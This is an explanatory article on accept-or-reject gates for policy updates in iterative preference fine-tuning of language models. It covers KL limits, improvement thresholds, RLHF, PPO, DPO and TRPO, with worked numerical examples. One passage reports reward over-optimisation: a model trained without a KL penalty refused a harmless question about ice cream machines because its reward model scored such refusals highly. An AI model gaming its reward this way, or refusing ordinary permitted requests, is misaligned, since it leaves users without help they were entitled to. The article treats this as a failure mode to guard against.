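# KL limits and improvement thresholds for accepting or rejecting policy updates in iterative fine-tuning

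## What iterative preference training is and what a gate does

Iterative preference training fine-tunes a language model in repeated rounds, using judgements about which of the model's own responses are better. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and this probability distribution is its policy. Each round turns the current policy into a new one. Somebody then has to decide whether the new policy should replace the old one, because training can make the model worse.

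A gate is a rule for accepting or rejecting a new policy after testing it. It can use a KL limit, which caps how far the new policy's response probabilities may differ from those of a reference policy. It can also use an improvement threshold, the smallest gain in an evaluation score that justifies switching to the new policy.

### One round

The incumbent is the policy the developers last accepted. In each round, the incumbent generates two or more responses to each prompt in a batch. People, or a model trained on earlier human choices, compare the responses and mark the preferred one. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred responses more probable and the others less probable, producing a new policy called the candidate. In the simplest version, the candidate automatically becomes the incumbent for the next round.

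Developers repeat preference training because old comparisons become less relevant as the policy changes. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a finite set of comparisons cannot cover all possible prompts and responses. As the policy changes, it produces responses unlike any that people have judged, and a new round collects judgements on those responses. According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the process weekly, with crowdworkers judging responses from each new model. The Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the data mixture throughout.

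Xiong and colleagues also define the loop formally. In each round, the algorithm updates a pair of policies on all the data so far, draws a batch of prompts, samples one response to each prompt from each policy, and collects a preference between the two responses. The loop has no step for rejecting the new policy and keeping the old one. The best-known recipe is similar. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, calls for collecting new comparisons on the "current best policy". This requires ranking the policies, but the recipe's three steps don't include a rule for doing so. OpenAI also iterated less than the recipe allows, and most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

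### KL divergence

Training algorithms and gates both need a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that two policies give to outputs drawn from the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

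Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, the candidate 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the candidate from the reference is then

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.109 - 0.089 = 0.020 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping the two policies in the formula also gives about 0.020 here, but the two directions give clearly different values for larger moves. If the candidate assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 nats in one direction and 0.51 in the other. A KL limit therefore needs a stated direction as well as a number.

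Real responses are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of how reinforcement learning shifts a model's token probabilities, gives an identity for the divergence over whole sequences. It equals the sum, over positions, of the divergences between next-token distributions, averaged over the partial responses that the first policy generates. A response of 100 tokens with 0.020 nats at each position thus has a total divergence of 2.0 nats. A limit of "0.02" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a token or to a response, and developers have to estimate either quantity from samples.

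### Reward models, PPO, DPO and GRPO

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and the training set held about 33,000 prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that those labellers agreed with one another about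 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect fit would reflect a good deal of disagreement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for people. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

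where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term. The classic optimiser is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, not on language models. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. To stop those steps from running too far, it clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to an interval such as 0.8 to 1.2, beyond which a further move in the favoured direction earns nothing. (For a language model, an action is a token.) OpenAI trained InstructGPT with that interval and with $\beta = 0.02$. The two devices measure from different places: the KL term from a fixed reference, the clip from whichever policy wrote the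 current batch.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another, which leaves a loss that involves only the policy, the reference and the labelled pairs of preferred ($y_w$) and rejected ($y_l$) responses:

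$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as only implicit, through the reference model. DPO computes its loss on responses in the dataset, never on fresh samples from the policy, so a run doesn't produce a KL figure, and developers who want one must measure it afterwards.

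Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO from researchers at DeepSeek. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and credits each with its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group mean replaces the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. Much of the work with GRPO uses rewards that a program can verify, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer, instead of human preferences. The KL term is optional in this family. *iGRPO* (2026), an iterative version for reasoning tasks, compares several values of the KL coefficient $\beta$ and settles on zero to save overhead, so its objective has no term pulling the policy back towards a reference.

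### Penalty, constraint and gate

KL divergence can enter this process in three ways, which writers often confuse. The $\beta$ term in the RLHF objective is a penalty that grows with the policy's divergence from the reference policy, so the policy still moves if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the output. But it doesn't set a limit on the divergence, which also depends on the scale of the reward. In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, suppose $\beta = 0.1$. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.04 higher, the best policy under the objective gives the answers probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is 0.020 nats. If the difference is 0.4, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the divergence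 is 0.60 nats. Scaling the reward up tenfold therefore increases the divergence about thirtyfold.

A constraint fixes the distance instead. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, maximises a surrogate objective, which is an estimate of the new policy's performance computed from the old policy's samples, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}} \,\|\, \pi)\big] \le \delta$$

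The policies that satisfy the inequality form the trust region, the set close enough to the old policy for the estimate to be reliable. Schulman and colleagues explain that TRPO uses a hard constraint because no single $\beta$ works well across different problems, or even throughout training on one problem. TRPO solves an approximate version of the problem and then shortens the step until the KL divergence measured on the samples is within $\delta$. This limits each update and, under further assumptions, supports a guarantee of improvement. The total change is still unbounded, so a hundred updates within $\delta$ can move a policy far from where it started.

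PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move probability ratios outside a set interval, but it doesn't forbid the move or use a KL figure, so it is not a constraint of this kind. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes it as limiting policy updates only "heuristically". In the two-answer example, the probability ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, exactly the ends of the usual interval, so clipping would remove the incentive to go further at a divergence of 0.020 nats. Schulman and colleagues also report a divergence of about 0.02 after the first PPO update on a simulated hopping robot.

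Finally, a gate acts on the candidate after training has finished. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) introduces one for a model that receives a sequence of factual edits. Each edit arrives as a LoRA update, a compact set of weight changes that can be scaled up or down. If the full update stays within a budget for forgetting, which can be a KL limit, the gate merges it. Otherwise, a binary search looks for the largest scaling factor that satisfies the budget, and the gate rejects the edit if even the smallest permitted factor fails. The experiments used question-answering facts and Qwen2.5-7B, not preference training. The paper also blurs the three uses when it states that TRPO and PPO both "explicitly restrict updates whose KL distance exceeds a threshold", which is true of TRPO but not of PPO with clipping.

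A gate can apply any test, including human comparisons and benchmarks that no optimiser could differentiate, and a candidate that fails does not replace the incumbent. But a gate cannot improve a bad candidate, and rejecting one wastes the computation used to train it. Hoy and Celik add that each test takes extra computation and that a strict gate sometimes rejects edits that would have been beneficial overall. Developers can combine a penalty in the reward, a constraint on each step and a gate at the end of the round in the same run.

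### The two-part rule

Write $\pi_{\mathrm{inc}}$ for the incumbent, $\pi_{\mathrm{cand}}$ for the candidate and $S$ for an evaluation score. The rule that combines the two tests is to accept the candidate if and only if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{cand}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad S(\pi_{\mathrm{cand}}) - S(\pi_{\mathrm{inc}}) \ge \tau$$

Here $\delta$ is the KL limit and $\tau$ is the improvement threshold. The KL test compares the candidate with the reference policy, which may be several rounds old, while the score test compares it with the incumbent. When a candidate fails, the developers can shrink the update and test again, or roll back by restoring the incumbent's weights and training state.

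Published systems implement parts of this. Hoy and Celik's gate allows a limited amount of harm and requires no minimum gain. In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) restore the previous checkpoint when they reject a candidate during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Their test, which differs from the two above, estimates whether a candidate loses performance when it moves from the software that trains it to the software that serves it. These programs can give the same response different probabilities even when the weights are identical.

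A KL limit alone is not enough, because KL divergence does not distinguish an improvement from a regression, a fall in some capability or behaviour. Suppose the reference gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and only the first is correct. A candidate that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 has improved and one that gives it 0.4 has regressed, but both are 0.020 nats from the reference. Averaging over prompts can also hide a much worse regression. Suppose the reference gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of prompt with probability 0.01 and the candidate gives it with probability 0.99. The divergence on those prompts is 4.5 nats. If they make up one in a thousand of the test prompts and nothing else has changed, the average is 0.0045 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence in the first example.

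Two experiments suggest the same thing, though neither tested a KL gate on preference-trained weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's first RLHF runs got worse at the reading-comprehension benchmarks SQuADv2 and DROP despite a KL penalty, and that mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reduced these declines. Hoy and Celik found that gates with different criteria allowed similar amounts of KL drift but left the model with different accuracy.

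The simplest weakness of the score test is noise. If judges compare a candidate with an equally good incumbent on 500 prompts, with no ties, the candidate will win at least 52 per cent of the comparisons about one time in five. With 52 per cent as the threshold, the chance of at least one false improvement over ten rounds of such candidates is about nine in ten. To guard against false improvements, *ReForge* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the programs that choose video quality during streaming, requires a new program to beat the deployed one on a fresh random seed. The model designed the program from results on the old seed, so a gain there may hold only for those episodes. These programs are not language models trained on preferences, but the same reasoning applies to any candidate evaluated on the data used to build it.

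Fresh prompts do not help when the score is wrong. Over-optimisation means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for falls. *SuperHF* (2023) gives an example from a model trained with no KL penalty. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards and could not continue. The reward model scored such replies highly and would have done so on any new set of prompts. The KL limit supports the score test in such cases. According to Xiong and colleagues, a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses tracks true quality well at first but becomes less reliable as the distribution shifts, so a candidate's score deserves more trust if the candidate stays close. The reward model can also be wrong about responses close to the reference, and a candidate that exploits an error there will pass both tests.

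## Why a small KL step can guarantee improvement

The oldest form of the two-part rule comes from numerical optimisation. A trust-region method limits the length of each step, compares the actual improvement with the predicted improvement, and stays at the old point if the result is too poor. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea, using KL divergence to measure the length of a step. They also proved that if a candidate's estimated gain is large enough relative to its KL divergence from the incumbent, its true performance cannot be lower than the incumbent's.

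### The ratio test

Suppose an analyst wants to maximise a function $f$. At the current point $x$, a trust-region method builds a simpler function $m$, often a quadratic, that resembles $f$ near $x$. It finds the step $p$ that maximises $m$ within a radius $\Delta$, evaluates $f$ at the new point, and computes

$$\rho = \frac{f(x+p) - f(x)}{m(x+p) - m(x)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. According to the NEOS Guide's *Trust-Region Methods*, an optimisation reference, the method usually accepts the step if $\rho$ is at least a small constant, typically 0.0001, and otherwise stays at $x$. The ratio also sets the next radius. UW-Madison's *Lecture 24 trust region* (2025) recommends trying a wider region after a large positive ratio and considering a narrower one after a small or negative ratio.

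For example, let $f(x) = \sin x$, start at $x = 0$, and use the straight line $m(x) = x$ as the model. The line fits well near zero and badly further out:

| Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | accept, widen |
| 3 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.05 | accept, narrow |
| 4 | 4 | −0.76 | −0.19 | reject, narrow |

The radius corresponds to the KL limit $\delta$, and the required ratio corresponds to the improvement threshold $\tau$. But the ratio test requires a share of the predicted gain, while $\tau$ is a fixed amount, and a failed test changes the limit for the next attempt. The test also relies on exact values of $f$, whereas developers can only estimate a policy's performance from samples collected by running it. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) nevertheless applies the ratio to reinforcement learning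 and proves a lower bound on it for policies that draw their actions from a normal distribution.

### The performance difference identity

In reinforcement learning, a policy passes through a series of states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ and chooses an action $a_t$ in each. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Each step brings a reward $r_t$, which may be zero until the response is complete. The performance of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward,

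$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Their difference is the advantage, $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$. It measures how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ throughout. The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$.

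Write $\pi$ for the incumbent and $\pi'$ for the candidate. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove the performance difference identity:

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The states and actions come from the candidate policy, while the advantages are those of the incumbent. The proof uses the fact that each advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, every value term except the first cancels. The rewards add up to $J(\pi')$, and the remaining term, $-V_\pi(s_0)$, averages to $-J(\pi)$.

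A candidate whose expected advantage is zero or positive in every state therefore cannot be worse than the incumbent. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), which introduced TRPO, points out that estimation errors will usually make the expected advantage negative in some states. Whether the candidate is better then depends on how often it visits those states, which developers don't know before they run it.

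### The surrogate objective

The surrogate objective avoids this problem by using the incumbent's states instead:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted number of times the incumbent visits state $s$. Developers can estimate the surrogate from the incumbent's samples by weighting each sampled action by $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$.

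Using the incumbent's response frequencies in place of the candidate's can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose every response opens with "Yes" or "No", the incumbent uses each half the time, and the average reward is 0.5 after either opening. A candidate opens with "Yes" 90 per cent of the time. It writes better explanations after "No", which raise the average reward there by 0.12, and worse ones after "Yes", which lower it by 0.10. The surrogate gain, calculated with the incumbent's frequencies, is $0.5 \times 0.12 - 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.01$, but the actual change with the candidate's frequencies is $0.1 \times 0.12 - 0.9 \times 0.10 = -0.078$.

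If every probability moves only a fraction $u$ of the way from the incumbent to the candidate, the surrogate gain becomes $0.01u$ and the error becomes $0.088u^2$. The error scales with $u^2$ because it is the product of two changes, one in the opening and one in the explanation that follows. The true change is $0.01u - 0.088u^2$, which is positive when $u$ is below about 0.11. A step of 5 per cent raises the average reward by 0.00028, even though the full step greatly lowers it.

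More generally, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true performance at the incumbent policy, so a sufficiently small step that improves one also improves the other. Schulman and colleagues note that this does not establish how small the step must be.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford derived a safe step size for one kind of update. They were responding to a weakness in greedy methods, which switch to the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the worst error in the value estimates is $e$, a greedy update can reduce performance by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 1.98, almost twice the scale.

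Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a proposed policy $\pi'$ into the incumbent with a small weight $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s)$$

In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the bound is

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) \ge L_\pi(\pi_{\mathrm{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon_{\pi'}\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

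where $\epsilon_{\pi'}$ is the largest absolute expected advantage of the proposed policy's actions in any state. The surrogate gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, as in the example with the two openings. Any proposal with a positive average advantage in the incumbent's states therefore yields an improvement if $\alpha$ is small enough.

The full algorithm includes a stopping rule that works like an improvement threshold. Let $R$ be the largest possible reward and $\kappa$ a chosen tolerance. In each round, the algorithm estimates the proposal's average advantage to within $\kappa/3$. It stops and returns the incumbent if the estimate $\hat{A}$ is below $2\kappa/3$. Otherwise it updates the policy with

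$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\hat{A} - \kappa/3)}{4R}$$

Subtracting $\kappa/3$ allows for sampling error and is an early use of a statistical lower bound to decide on an update. Kakade and Langford prove that, with high probability, every update improves performance and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\kappa^2$ proposals. They scale values by $1-\gamma$, so performance lies between 0 and $R$. With $R = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the limit is 7,200 proposals, and each accepted proposal is guaranteed to improve performance by at least 0.00014. If also $\gamma = 0.99$ and the estimated advantage is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 1/6,000.

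Besides the tiny steps, the mixture itself is an obstacle to using this with language models. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their output probabilities, so an exact mixture would have to run both networks at every token, and each accepted update would add another network. Schulman and colleagues call mixture policies "unwieldy and restrictive in practice". *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no version of conservative policy iteration for function approximation (methods such as neural networks) yet keeps the guarantee at every step.

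### The TRPO bound

Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. In their version, $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the incumbent and the candidate in any state, rather than the mixing weight. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

Their proof imagines running both policies with the same random numbers. It is possible to pair the random choices so that, in any given state, the policies choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states and the surrogate is correct. An error at step $t$ requires two disagreements: an earlier one that led the candidate to a different state, and another at step $t$ itself, since actions identical to the incumbent's have an average advantage of zero. The chance of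 an earlier disagreement is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, and the error at step $t$ is at most

$$4\epsilon\alpha\left(1-(1-\alpha)^t\right), \qquad \epsilon = \max_{s,a}|A_\pi(s,a)|$$

Adding up the discounted errors gives

$$\frac{4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-\alpha)\right)} \le \frac{4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The last step brings in KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality states that the square of the total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 against 0.6 and 0.4, the squared distance is 0.01, and half the KL divergence is only slightly more. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker version without the factor of one half, and obtain

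$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi,\pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence of the incumbent from the candidate in any state.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on a candidate's true performance. At the incumbent, the KL divergence is zero and the bound equals $J(\pi)$. If the bound for a candidate is larger than $J(\pi)$, the candidate's true performance must be larger too. An algorithm that maximises the bound in every round therefore never gets worse.

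The surrogate gain must therefore exceed $C$ times the KL divergence. Small steps make this test easier to pass because halving a short step roughly halves the surrogate gain but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. So if the surrogate improves in some direction, a short enough step in that direction will pass.

Current work on language models starts from the same result. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bases a family of training algorithms on the total variation version. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the KL version for models that train on verifiable rewards, with the maximum taken over prompts. It adds that the guarantee holds for either direction of KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance in terms of either one.

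### How large the penalty is

Take $\gamma = 0.999$, which gives substantial weight to rewards a thousand tokens ahead, together with $\epsilon = 1$ and a maximum KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token. Then

$$C = \frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.999}{(0.001)^2} = 3{,}996{,}000$$

and the penalty is $3{,}996{,}000 \times 0.001$, or about 4,000. If the reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, no update can reduce performance by more than 1, so a bound that allows a loss of thousands is useless. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would require a KL divergence of about 0.0000000025 nats in every state.

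Much of the penalty of 4,000 comes from simplifying the bound. Before the denominator becomes $(1-\gamma)^2$, the expression on the left of the inequality in the proof gives a penalty of about 123 for the same numbers. Restoring the factor of one half in Pinsker's inequality lowers it to about 86, which is still far too large to certify any update on this scale. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the classical bounds grow with the square of the number of tokens, and they derive tighter ones.

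Treating the whole response as a single action makes the penalty disappear. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so there are no later states for it to change, and $\gamma$ and therefore $C$ are zero. The surrogate then equals the true performance, but it is much harder to estimate because each sampled response is weighted by the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If each token in a 1,000-token response is 1 per cent more probable under the candidate, the weight is about 21,000, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate.

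### TRPO's line search

Schulman and colleagues recognised that the penalty would make steps too small to be useful. TRPO therefore replaces it with the limit $\delta$ on the average KL divergence over the states that the incumbent visits. Each update has four steps:

1. The incumbent generates samples, and the algorithm estimates the advantages of the sampled actions.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient $g$ of the surrogate and a matrix $H$ that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows when the weights change. For a small weight change $d$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$.
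3. It computes the natural-gradient direction $H^{-1}g$ and multiplies it by $\sqrt{2\delta/(g^{\top}H^{-1}g)}$, which makes the approximate KL divergence equal to $\delta$.
4. It measures the KL divergence and the surrogate at the new weights. If the divergence exceeds $\delta$ or the surrogate has not improved, it shortens the step by a constant factor and tries again. It accepts the first step that passes both tests.

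The natural gradient accounts for the very different effects that equal changes in the weights can have on a policy's output. Consider a policy with one weight, $\theta$, that gives the first of two answers the probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model. A KL limit of 0.01 allows $\theta$ to change by about 0.28 if that probability is 0.5, and by about 1.42 if it is 0.99.

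The second case also shows the need for a line search. Suppose the surrogate favours the other answer, so the update lowers $\theta$ by 1.42. The probability falls from 0.99 to 0.960, and the actual KL divergence is 0.017, well above the limit, because the approximation is poor when the probability is so close to 1. A step 80 per cent as long brings the probability to 0.969 and the divergence to 0.0096, which is within the limit. The factor of 0.8 is the default in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, OpenAI's documentation for a teaching version of the algorithm. OpenAI has found that the full step usually passes, and that one reduction is usually enough when it does not. Schulman and colleagues report, however, that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

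Some implementations come even closer to the classical ratio test. *Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO)*, a documentation page for the reinforcement-learning library skrl, describes a line search that accepts an update only if its KL divergence is below $\delta$ and its surrogate gain is more than half the gain predicted from the gradient. Within a single training step, the search shrinks the update until it passes both tests, or restores the old policy after ten failed attempts.

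However, the numerator in the classical test is the change in the function the analyst cares about, while in the code it is the change in the surrogate, recalculated at the new weights on the same samples. OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, logs this figure as the "actual" improvement. The line search can therefore detect a step too long for the linear approximation, but it can't detect an error in the surrogate itself, which would require new samples from the candidate. A gate at the end of a round can collect those samples, which is the main thing it adds to the tests inside training.

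### What the theorem still justifies

The theorem supports the structure of the method better than it supports any particular value of $\delta$. It shows why the tolerable distance depends on the expected gain, why the algorithm should measure distance between output distributions rather than weights, and why it needs fresh samples after each update. It also centres the trust region on the policy that generated the samples. A limit measured from a reference policy several rounds old may be useful for other reasons, but this proof doesn't support it. The proof also doesn't help with large policy changes. At 2.0 nats, the divergence of the 100-token response in the earlier example, Pinsker's inequality only bounds the total variation distance by 1, which is true of any two policies.

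Replacing the penalty with a limit also changes what the theorem can promise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that an update which maximises the surrogate within an average KL limit satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_{\pi'}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_{\pi'}$ is again the largest absolute expected advantage in any state, now for the candidate's actions. The reasoning is simple: the incumbent satisfies the limit and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy within the limit has a gain of at least zero, and only the approximation error can reduce performance. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had already derived a guarantee of this kind for TRPO. It is a ceiling on the loss, with no promise of a gain, and the ceiling is high. With TRPO's experimental settings of $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma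 = 0.99$, it is 1,400 times $\epsilon_{\pi'}$. Achiam and colleagues apply the same argument to costs such as safety violations, so a KL limit also bounds the damage to a second measure, with an equally large constant.

TRPO limits the average KL divergence over states, but the original bound uses the maximum, which is impractical to control when there are many states. Achiam and colleagues partly close this gap by showing that a bound can use the average if it keeps the worst-case advantage as a factor. Schulman and colleagues could compare the two limits only on a simple pole-balancing task, where limiting the maximum led to somewhat slower learning but a similar outcome.

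Experiments with simulated robots in "Trust Region Policy Optimization" favour a fixed KL limit over a fixed penalty. The tasks were swimming, hopping and walking, with five runs per algorithm. TRPO learned all three, but the natural-gradient method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best step size from a search. However, the robot policies had at most about 8,200 weights, and the simulator supplied the true reward. The results show that the approximations can work, but they are weak evidence about what $\delta$ to use for a language model with billions of weights.

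The guarantee also assumes exact advantages, but in practice they have to be estimated. Schulman and colleagues leave estimation error out of their theory for simplicity. Kakade and Langford include it, but their estimator samples actions uniformly at random, and the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of possible actions. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that factor is ten billion. Sampling from the policy itself avoids this factor but leaves errors that depend on the batch and the estimation method. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration*, approximation errors in the value estimates can make learning unstable even with unlimited data.

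The guarantee also applies only to average performance over one distribution of starting states, which for a language model means one distribution of prompts. Kakade and Langford start their algorithm from a wide range of states so that it learns about situations the incumbent rarely reaches. They acknowledge that an update cannot always improve performance on both this broad starting distribution and the one the developers care about. A candidate that provably improves on the training prompts may still get worse on the prompts users send.

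Schulman and colleagues worked with simulators and games that came with a reward, but preference training has to estimate it. Here $J$ is the expected score from a reward model, and the theorem guarantees improvement only in that score. Suppose the score is always within $e$ of a response's true reward. If a candidate's expected score rises by $G$, its true improvement is at least $G - 2e$, because the score may be $e$ too low for the incumbent and $e$ too high for the candidate. With $e = 0.05$, a guaranteed gain of 0.02 in the score is compatible with a true loss of 0.08. Developers rarely have a value of $e$ that holds for every response a candidate may generate.

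## Measuring KL divergence and setting its limit

A KL gate compares the measured KL divergence with the limit $\delta$. Two teams can measure the same pair of policies and get values hundreds of times apart, because the result depends on which policy comes first, how they average over tokens and prompts, which unit they use, and how they estimate the divergence from samples.

### Direction

Suppose the reference policy gives an answer with probability 0.01 and the candidate raises this to 0.5, leaving the relative odds of all other answers unchanged. With the candidate first in the formula, the divergence is

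$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.956 - 0.342 = 1.61 \text{ nats.}$$

With the reference first, it is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx -0.039 + 0.676 = 0.64 \text{ nats.}$$

If the candidate instead lowers an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the two figures are swapped. Candidate-first KL is therefore more sensitive to new behaviour, and reference-first KL to lost behaviour. If the candidate stops giving an answer that the reference gave half the time, candidate-first KL is only 0.69 nats, while reference-first KL is infinite.

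The two-part rule computes KL with the candidate first, as the RLHF penalty does, so developers need new responses from every candidate. Reference-first KL takes less compute to measure repeatedly, because developers can store one set of reference responses and score each new candidate on it.

The labels "forward" and "reverse" are ambiguous about the direction of the KL divergence. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of what models forget during fine-tuning, uses "forward KL" for the version with the original model first, while *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the version with the fine-tuned model first.

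### Tokens, responses and units

The divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. A per-token average removes this effect and can be computed in two ways. Sabbaghi and colleagues average within each response and then across responses. *KDRL* (2025), a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a teacher model, averages over the tokens of all responses together. For a 10-token response with 0.5 nats per token and a 990-token response with 0.01, the first method gives 0.255 nats per token and the second gives 0.015.

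Per-token averages can also hide a change in one decisive token. If the candidate raises the probability of opening with "Sure" instead of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.99, the divergence at that token is 4.5 nats. If the probabilities for the next 499 tokens are unchanged, the average is 0.009 nats per token. A limit on the whole response would count the full 4.5 nats, but it would also penalise a candidate simply for writing longer answers.

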